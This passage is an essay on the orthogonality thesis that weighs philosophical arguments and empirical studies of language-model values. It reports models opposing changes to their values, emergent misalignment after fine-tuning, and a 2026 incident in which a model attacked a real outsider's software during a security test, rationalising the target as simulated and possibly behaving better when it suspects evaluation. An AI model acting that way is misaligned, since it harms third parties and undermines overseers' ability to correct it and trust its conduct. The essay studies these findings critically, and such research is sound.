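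The bargaining argument doesn't support Land's conclusion either. A more intelligent agent will probably understand game theory better, so its goals may well depend on its intelligence. But a staple maximiser would have the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser to become trustworthy, and neither would have reason to value intelligence for its own sake.

### Evolved minds and designed minds

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way the orthogonality thesis suggests. Heylighen starts from the fact that living things must constantly rebuild themselves from food and other resources, and die if they stop. Natural selection has therefore given them ways to tell what helps them from what harms them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it can find out whether the berry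 is poisonous. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by stopping a bad action before it kills the animal.

More advanced animals can also avoid a thorn bush by imagining the pain of stepping into it. Their perception and their values evolved together, so they notice what matters to them and ignore most of the rest. Heylighen says these mechanisms don't form a single utility function, because different ones take over in different situations. This is a convincing account of why evolved minds tend to have certain kinds of goals. It also fits badly with Land's claim that one drive ends up above all the others.

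Heylighen doesn't think the evolved drive to survive carries over to current AI. People select language models for being useful, and a model simply stops if its electricity fails. He concludes that such systems have no reason of their own to seek power. Boudry similarly concludes in *What Does AI Want?* that AI wants "nothing much". But an AI can have a reason to survive without an evolved drive, because survival is useful for almost any goal.

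Heylighen thinks one part of his case applies to every real intelligence. No agent can examine every possible plan, so it needs some way to ignore most of them, and he argues that values provide it. Language models learn their values, along with their knowledge, from human writing, so he assigns zero probability to a model suggesting that a factory make paperclips out of people.

An intelligent agent needs a way to decide what is relevant, but that method doesn't have to come from human values. A chess program can ignore unpromising moves because it has learned which positions lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could learn to focus on whatever affects paperclips. Heylighen has shown that knowledge is of little use without some values, but not that high intelligence requires any particular ones.

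His confidence about language models is also hard to reconcile with his warning that an AI trying to save its user's job might gather material to blackmail the user's boss. He proposes explicit safeguards to prevent this, which would hardly be needed if learned values reliably ruled out harmful means.

Heylighen's biological argument would become much more relevant if AIs began to reproduce independently. Selection could then favour whatever makes an AI produce the most copies, even if this conflicts with being useful to people. He compares the result to a computer virus intelligent enough to adapt, and recommends not giving AI agents the power to replicate.

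## Definitions of intelligence that include judging ends

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to examine its goal, see that making paperclips isn't worth destroying a planet, and adopt a better one. On this view, intelligence includes the ability to tell which goals are worth having. Bostrom's definition leaves this ability out because it covers only skill at achieving goals.

### Hume's beliefs and Parfit's Tuesdays

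David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing that a glass contains water makes you reach for it only if you want a drink. If Hume was right, a mind could keep acquiring true beliefs forever without acquiring a new final goal.

Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that cruelty is bad gives any agent some motive to avoid it, an agent could have another desire that always outweighs that motive. It could also be extremely intelligent without ever forming motivating beliefs. Or its design could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, even though it reliably pursues some goal.

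Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a man whose preferences look irrational in themselves. He cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a label, so his preference doesn't come from a factual mistake. Parfit calls him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

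Bostrom takes no side on whether a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. He says only that such a man could be very intelligent, because he could be excellent at predicting, planning and finding means to his odd ends. If an operation would involve 10 units of pain on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday, the man counts these as 0 and 1 when planning, so he correctly chooses Tuesday given his ends.

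The example is slightly awkward, because the man does mind pain once Tuesday arrives. Each Tuesday he will want to postpone the operation by another week. He will have it only if he foresees this and arranges for someone to hold him to his plan. That takes more skill at planning, so the example still supports Bostrom. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this difficulty, since it wants the same thing every day.

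Bostrom adds that his thesis could be true even if there were objective moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be superb at achieving its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that, on almost any view, taking suitable means to one's ends is an essential part of practical rationality, and that some philosophers have thought it is the whole of it. Bostrom's thesis requires only that an agent can have this part without the rest. His critics doubt that this is possible, at least in a mind powerful enough to be dangerous.

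### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this doubt into an objection to the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. They reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
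3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, in a much greater amount. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal an agent has. The argument then has the same flaw as "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", which uses "light" in two senses.

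One way to repair the argument is to have "intelligence" mean general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that the second premise then looks false. They argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop counting, so a mind that greatly exceeded humans in nearly every respect should be able to do the same.

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence throughout, which makes the first premise doubtful. Programs already play Go and chess far better than people, and they aren't a threat, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider the world outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of all this could never think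 that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they consider any line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

In one analogy, instrumental intelligence is like a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence is like a commander, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the commander freely revises only her instrumental goals, while her final goal is still to win the war. A dangerous paperclip maximiser would behave the same way.

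In the discussion of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online post about the paper, one critic offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample because it is superintelligent and its goal never changes. Another participant replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show what would happen to an agent that could. Human beings are a fairer test, and a third participant pointed to Andrew Wiles, who set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and to a Buddhist seeking nirvana. Both have general intelligence, but their aims are very different, and they can pursue them for many years.

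### Judging a goal by the goal

Müller and Cannon consider four things that might prevent a superintelligence from improving its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect and never revise the goal, or revise it and not act on the new one. They find all four implausible because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers each point:

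- A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because it could do any thinking that humans can do.
- It would sometimes do so, though how often is an open question and may depend on its design.
- It would rarely or never change the goal as a result, except in special situations.
- It would act on whatever goal it then had, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals at that moment is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so by the usual argument for goal-content integrity, it will normally keep its goal.

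In Häggström's exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser agrees, but for the sake of paperclips, as in the bargaining cases that Häggström helped to devise.

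Häggström also replies to the claim that a Go-playing superintelligence couldn't have certain thoughts. He argues that it could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad without accepting that it is. Intelligence also helps a mind reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same. Häggström accepts that this reading of "bad" won't satisfy anyone who thinks that some things are bad whatever an agent wants.

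The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. The answer also makes his claim hard to test, since he can redescribe any machine that seems to change its goal as one that had a different goal from the start.

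*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the inference that an agent with a goal will protect that goal. A critic of the paper illustrates the dispute with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. On the paper's view, she isn't instrumentally irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day and no longer has a goal she could fail to achieve on the second. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly ensures there won't be one.

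The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. The paper's conclusion holds for an agent that wants only to avoid failing at whatever goal it has at the time. Häggström therefore needs to assume that a superintelligence cares about future outcomes even if it will no longer have its current goal when they occur. This is a natural assumption about a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone. The timing problem also gives an agent no reason to replace a bad goal with a good one.

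Reflection might also remove some goals without leading every agent to the same one. A participant in the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. They might drop their inconsistent beliefs and still never switch sides, because their loyalties came from where they grew up and not from an argument. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, allows for a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to make sure that an AI started close enough to a good one.

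### A superintelligence that discovers moral truths

Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or wants, expect that a superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would abandon it. They argue that it would know calculus, and that no bachelor is married, and that it could learn both by reasoning alone. A mind that could work out so much would, in their view, be oddly limited if it never discovered that suffering is bad. They grant that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but reply that we can also imagine a brilliant mind that rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

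The comparison with evolution is a good reply to anyone who thinks a paperclip maximiser is likely because it is imaginable. It doesn't touch the weak reading, which requires only that such an agent could exist. To show that every superintelligence would be moral, the realist needs three assumptions, which Häggström jointly calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
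- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

The assumption that moral truths exist has substantial support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 26% leaned the other way. Philosophers have no agreed way to settle the question.

It is less clear that intelligence would find these moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares them to mathematical truths but gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing on them, because how anyone discovers them remains an open question. A machine has a reason to look for errors in its mathematics because they will make its bridges fall down, but it can build sound bridges while wrongly believing that paperclips are the highest good. To predict people, it needs to know what they believe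 about ethics, but not whether they are right.

Dung reports one piece of historical evidence for a link, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, whereas much of the German population did, although Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. This is suggestive, but the Nazis also dismissed and persecuted many Jewish scientists, who didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose them. The scientists were also humans who had grown up caring about other people, so their example is weak evidence about a mind that never did.

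The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more general reason to expect a link between intelligence and goals. He suggests that learning to notice what matters for knowledge and learning to notice what matters ethically may depend on each other, citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible. Dung replies that moral reasoning is distinct from final goals, so a machine could give the best available answers to ethical questions and still not care about them.

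The assumption that moral knowledge leads to moral action is the most doubtful. It depends on motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. But a stronger motivation may override a minimal one. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

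Supporters of a stronger version of internalism can say that an agent with no motivation to act on a moral judgement never sincerely made it. They can say this of Dung's machine, which calls killing wrong and kills anyway. But then intelligence and learning aren't enough to produce a sincere moral judgement, so tying moral judgement more closely to motivation weakens the case that a superintelligence must make moral judgements at all.

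In the survey, about 41% of the specialists leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposite view. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The full set of assumptions is therefore a minority position even among experts, though these figures don't measure the probability that the views are true.

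Even if all three assumptions were true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if only pleasure mattered morally. A superintelligence might then convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure. This compromise is possible only if designers can choose the machine's values, and they could not choose the values of a machine that was bound to follow the moral truth.

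### Goals as signs

Another critique uses semiotics, the study of signs and how they get their meaning, to attack Bostrom's idea of a final goal. The critic argues that the reward that engineers build into a system is not yet a goal. To have a final goal, in the critic's view, the system needs a "higher-order sign", an internal sign that links what it is trying to bring about with its other signs for actions and things in the world.

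One critic argues that goals become more complex as intelligence rises, so a very intelligent agent can't have a very simple goal. A program that has learned to find yellow cheese in mazes may go after other yellow objects if someone turns the cheese white, because it has linked reward with the colour. A superintelligent program, in the critic's view, would know that it was in a game, that people had made the game, and that it might get yellow cheese by persuading them to change it. Its representation of the cheese would be connected to far more knowledge.

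One reader replied that we can describe both programs' goals from the outside as getting yellow cheese, and that people who worry about safety care what a machine is trying to bring about, not how complex its idea of cheese is. Another suggested that new knowledge could change a sign's connections without changing what it stands for. This seems right in ordinary cases. A chemist knows much more about water than a toddler, but the same glass will satisfy both. The exceptions are the cases of ontological change that troubled de Blanc and Taylor, in which an old concept no longer fits the new picture of the world.

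When the second reader asked which way goals would shift as intelligence rose, the critic couldn't name a direction. The critic expected only that agents with similar intelligence and surroundings would tend to have similar goals, and that AI systems would pick up human values along with human language. These are reasons to doubt that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, but the critic accepts that an AI with destructive aims is possible.

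### A dispute about facts or about a word?

Armstrong suggests dropping the word "intelligent", which helps show how much of this disagreement is verbal. Suppose a machine predicts events better than any government, carries out plans that nobody can stop, writes the best books on ethics, and turns the Earth into paperclips. Someone who agrees that this machine could exist, but won't call it intelligent because its goal is foolish, disagrees with Bostrom only about vocabulary.

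*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the verbal dispute by using "intelligence" for the ability to pursue a goal and "wisdom" for the ability to judge whether and how to pursue it. The paper also considers the objection that wisdom is only more intelligence. On this view, a truly intelligent agent would look further ahead, consider everyone its actions affect and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve any goal. A paperclip maximiser would do these things, but it would consider people only as far as they affected the supply of paperclips.

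People may resist this division because "intelligent" is usually a compliment. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". If so, no definition of intelligence is entirely neutral, including Bostrom's. But a word that mixes praise with description can also mislead. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) investigates whether people infer that an intelligent machine is moral, and treats this inference as an apparent misconception.

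Some of the disagreement is about facts. Moral realists who accept all three assumptions must deny that the machine could exist, whether or not it would count as intelligent. Müller and Cannon are closer to Bostrom than they first appear, since they grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible and warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage. But they doubt that a machine could think broadly enough to escape human control and still never question its goal. The answer depends partly on whether Railton is right that ethical sensitivity and other abilities develop together, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

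## What AI models show about capability and values

Experiments on AI models can test only some readings of the orthogonality thesis. They can show that capability and values are correlated among the models companies have built, which would count against statistical independence. They can also refute a claim that some combination of capability and values is impossible, because one counterexample is enough. But nobody can test every possible mind, so no experiment can prove that intelligence and goals are independent in general, or that a particular combination of them is impossible.

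### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each pair appeared in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The researchers then looked for the average utility μ and variance σ² of each outcome that best fitted the model's choices:

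P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are more consistent the better these utilities predict its choices.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more consistent preferences. One measure of consistency was how often a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would form such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

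Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think this test is too easy, because one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a charity might cure a mild illness, a disabling one or a fatal one. A model that prefers curing the mild illness to some other outcome should also prefer curing the fatal one to it. Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with 30 other statements and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. They report these results for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

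| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so consistency didn't simply rise with size. However, time to reason helped at every size, and thinking before answering is arguably part of intelligence. The test is also strict. A model fails if its rate of choosing the outcome dips from 50% to 48% at a single step. If seven different rates came in random order, they would rise all the way only once in 5,040 tries, so even 25% suggests some order. (This comparison is a little generous to the models, since one that always picks the outcome, whatever the version, also passes.)

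In the newest replication, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers chose between two tasks and then started work on the one they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices. The correlation was −0.67, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in that measure. The trend was much less certain for tasks from real occupations. Once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured the task in the first or second position, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models.

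These studies make it likely that capability and consistency are related, though not as neatly as the 2025 results suggested. That supports Taylor's expectation that intelligent agents will be closer to the expected-utility ideal. But consistent agents can still have very different goals, so evidence about what the models prefer is more important.

### Do they want the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, which they call utility convergence. This looks like evidence for the diagonality thesis, but some of their other results fit badly with the idea that intelligence makes agents value freedom of action. The researchers labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared these labels with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but more capable models favoured it no more than others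 did. Most of the larger models were strongly averse to coercive power.

Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity. This result is based on which futures the models said they preferred, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models actively resisting changes.

Wang and colleagues also found a good deal of agreement among the models. Models preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and nearly all of them disliked recommending products. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for kinds of question and around 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of job, where some pairs hardly agreed.

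When each of the 20 models wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When the researchers gave the models tools and free time, their choices diverged. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A study of only the models' writing would have found much more convergence than a study of what they did.

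It is also unclear how far a measured preference belongs to the model. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny valuing nationalities differently if asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries change with the context in which it is deployed. The network and what it has learned are the same in each context, so if its preferences change, capability alone can't determine them.

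These preferences also don't reliably affect how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept a writing task the same and varied only whether success would lead to an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake then rated the work. According to Wang and colleagues, the experiment found no reliable effect. A paperclip maximiser would work harder for a billion paperclips than for none, so these surveys may measure something quite different from a final goal.

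### Can values change while ability stays the same?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that AIs should enslave humans.

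It matters for the orthogonality thesis whether this training also made the model less capable. Betley and colleagues left out incoherent answers when they counted hostile ones, so the hostile answers at least made sense, but that is weak evidence that the model stayed as capable as before. Scores in mathematics, science and planning from before and after the training would be better evidence. Programming scores would be harder to interpret, because a model that tends to write flawed code will do badly even if it can write good code.

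In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This copy did not become hostile. Both copies had practised writing the same code, though for different apparent purposes, so a loss of programming skill can't easily explain why only one of them changed.

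This is good evidence that a modest amount of training can change a model's values a lot without destroying its general ability. It gives less support to the idea that an agent's goal is a separate component, because the researchers changed one narrow habit and the model's attitude to humanity changed too. An engineer might find it harder to make a model that sabotages code but is otherwise kind than one that is hostile in general.

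Training can also improve a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that weren't part of the training.

Some ways of training do make an agent's ability depend on its goal. Suppose engineers train an agent to play Minecraft and reward it only for finishing the game. It will hardly ever reach the reward by chance, so it learns very little. If they also reward it for exploring and collecting materials, it is more likely to become good enough to finish. With this method, an agent that values useful means for their own sake ends up more capable than one trained on the final goal alone. Dung allowed for this when he said that training works for almost any reward, since he excluded rewards that are too rare. A better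 method might remove the difference, so the example shows what current training tends to produce and does not affect the weak reading.

### A model that could recognise harm and went ahead

An incident in July 2026 is evidence against the view that a capable system will avoid an act once it understands that the act would hurt someone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a computer security exercise. The model, which had internet access, attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

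During the incident, Mythos 5 described the person it was targeting as a simulated part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation with no connection to the outside world. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

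With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But the additions didn't lower its attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Learning that a person would be hurt changed what the model said but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition stopped it in most runs. A model that treated harm to strangers as a strong reason not to act would have changed its behaviour without the prohibition. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three of the seven models.

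This behaviour fits Dung's argument that a machine could answer ethical questions well and still not care about the answers. Another possible explanation is that the models often failed to use what they knew. In the runs where they attacked, they explicitly reasoned about real-world harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. People absorbed in a difficult job can also forget something they would remember at once if asked.

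Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the person was real, it gave bad arguments more often than any other model they tested, and every clearly bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, though they call their evidence indirect. The excuses could even be a sign that harm mattered to the model a little, since a completely indifferent agent wouldn't need them. Or the model may just have learned that such reasoning tends to precede success.

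The researchers built 100 simulated security exercises to see how common the behaviour was, and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted it.

Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't necessarily show that values get worse with capability. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so they may have been less able to attack but no less willing.

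The low rate for Mythos 5.1 is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models might have better values, or they might behave better when they think someone is checking. Without this ambiguity, the low rate would be excellent evidence that a company can repair a model's values while keeping its abilities. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real person, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

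### Does pursuing a goal bring morality with it?

One recent argument for weakening the orthogonality thesis is that something like morality emerges in any agent with a goal. To make paperclips, an agent has to rank possible steps by how much they help and decide whether a large gain justifies a risk of losing everything. On this view, the final goal can still be arbitrary, but an agent with many competing goals might have to weigh so much that it would rarely do anything radical. With 1,000 goals, checking every combination would take about 10³⁰¹ operations.

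Models seem to rank means by their ends. Mazeika and colleagues gave them 20 small scenarios in which one of two situations led to a good or bad result, with different probabilities. The more capable the model, the more closely its ratings of the situations matched the results they led to. It is misleading to call this ability morality, since a thief planning a burglary has it too. Mythos 5 was presumably also ranking steps by their usefulness when it chose its attack, and this did not protect the person it attacked.

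The evidence also doesn't support the hope that having many goals would slow an agent down. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to complete many kinds of tasks. Like any real agent, Mythos 5 used shortcuts instead of comparing every combination of these aims, and it seems to have pursued its current task at the expense of the others. A system with thousands of goals might still be more cautious if someone balanced them well.

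### Why the models resemble each other

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models have similar values because they learned from overlapping collections of text. This explanation covers more than it might seem to, because it also predicts that larger models will be more alike. Suppose a model's rating of each outcome is the sum of an attitude common in the training text, which varies across outcomes by an amount C, and the model's own random error, which varies by N. The correlation between two such models is

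C / (C + N)

If C and N are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If larger models learn the text more accurately and N falls to a quarter of C, the correlation rises to 0.8. In this case, greater intelligence helps the models learn the text better, but their values all come from the text. Models trained only on writing that values paperclips would converge on valuing paperclips.

Similar fine-tuning could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that current methods of training on human feedback penalise diversity and reward answers that most people accept. In their own experiments, models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided ones that risked harm, as developers train them to do.

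Other preferences are harder to trace to fine-tuning. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this tendency grew with capability. They also tended to avoid real estate work. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent because no training objective obviously explains them. But human writing is full of complaints about tedious work, so a model could have picked up that preference from its training data. Betley's experiment also shows that fine-tuning can have broad effects that are hard to predict from the training examples.

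The remaining possibility is that intelligence pushes models towards the same values. Strong models did agree more with other strong models on occupational tasks, as we would expect if this were true. However, weak models also agreed more with other weak models, which Wang and colleagues take to suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently. The set of models with a median agreement of 0.79 on questions also includes quite weak ones. Shared text and similar fine-tuning can explain nearly everything in these studies, so there is little reason to add a separate effect of intelligence, though the data don't rule one out.

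To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train models that don't share a source of values. They could write two large bodies of text that contain the same science, history and mathematics but express different attitudes. In one, people might prize tradition and solitude, and in the other, novelty and company. They would train models of many sizes on each, give some of them one kind of fine-tuning and some another, and measure whether pairs of models became more alike as their capability rose. The explanations predict different answers:

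| Pair of models | Shared text | Similar fine-tuning | Intelligence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different text, same fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different text, different fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most. If models with nothing in common except their ability still moved towards the same preferences, that would be the first good evidence that intelligence makes particular values more likely. The researchers should record the models' behaviour as well as their stated preferences, and use situations that don't look like tests.

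A company could run a smaller, much cheaper version by comparing its own models before and after fine-tuning. This could show when the similarities appeared, at least in its own products. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell because they only had access to models that had already been fine-tuned.

The full experiment would be expensive, and the texts would be difficult to write because facts about history are full of people's opinions, and a model has to learn what humans care about in order to predict them. Even if all the models did converge, someone might be able to build an exception on purpose. Researchers could test that by giving some models an unusual preference, such as a love of solitude in a model trained only on the sociable texts, and training them to the same level of ability as the others. If this reliably took 10% more computing power whatever method the researchers used, then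 having the goal would itself require extra computing power, which the strong reading rules out.
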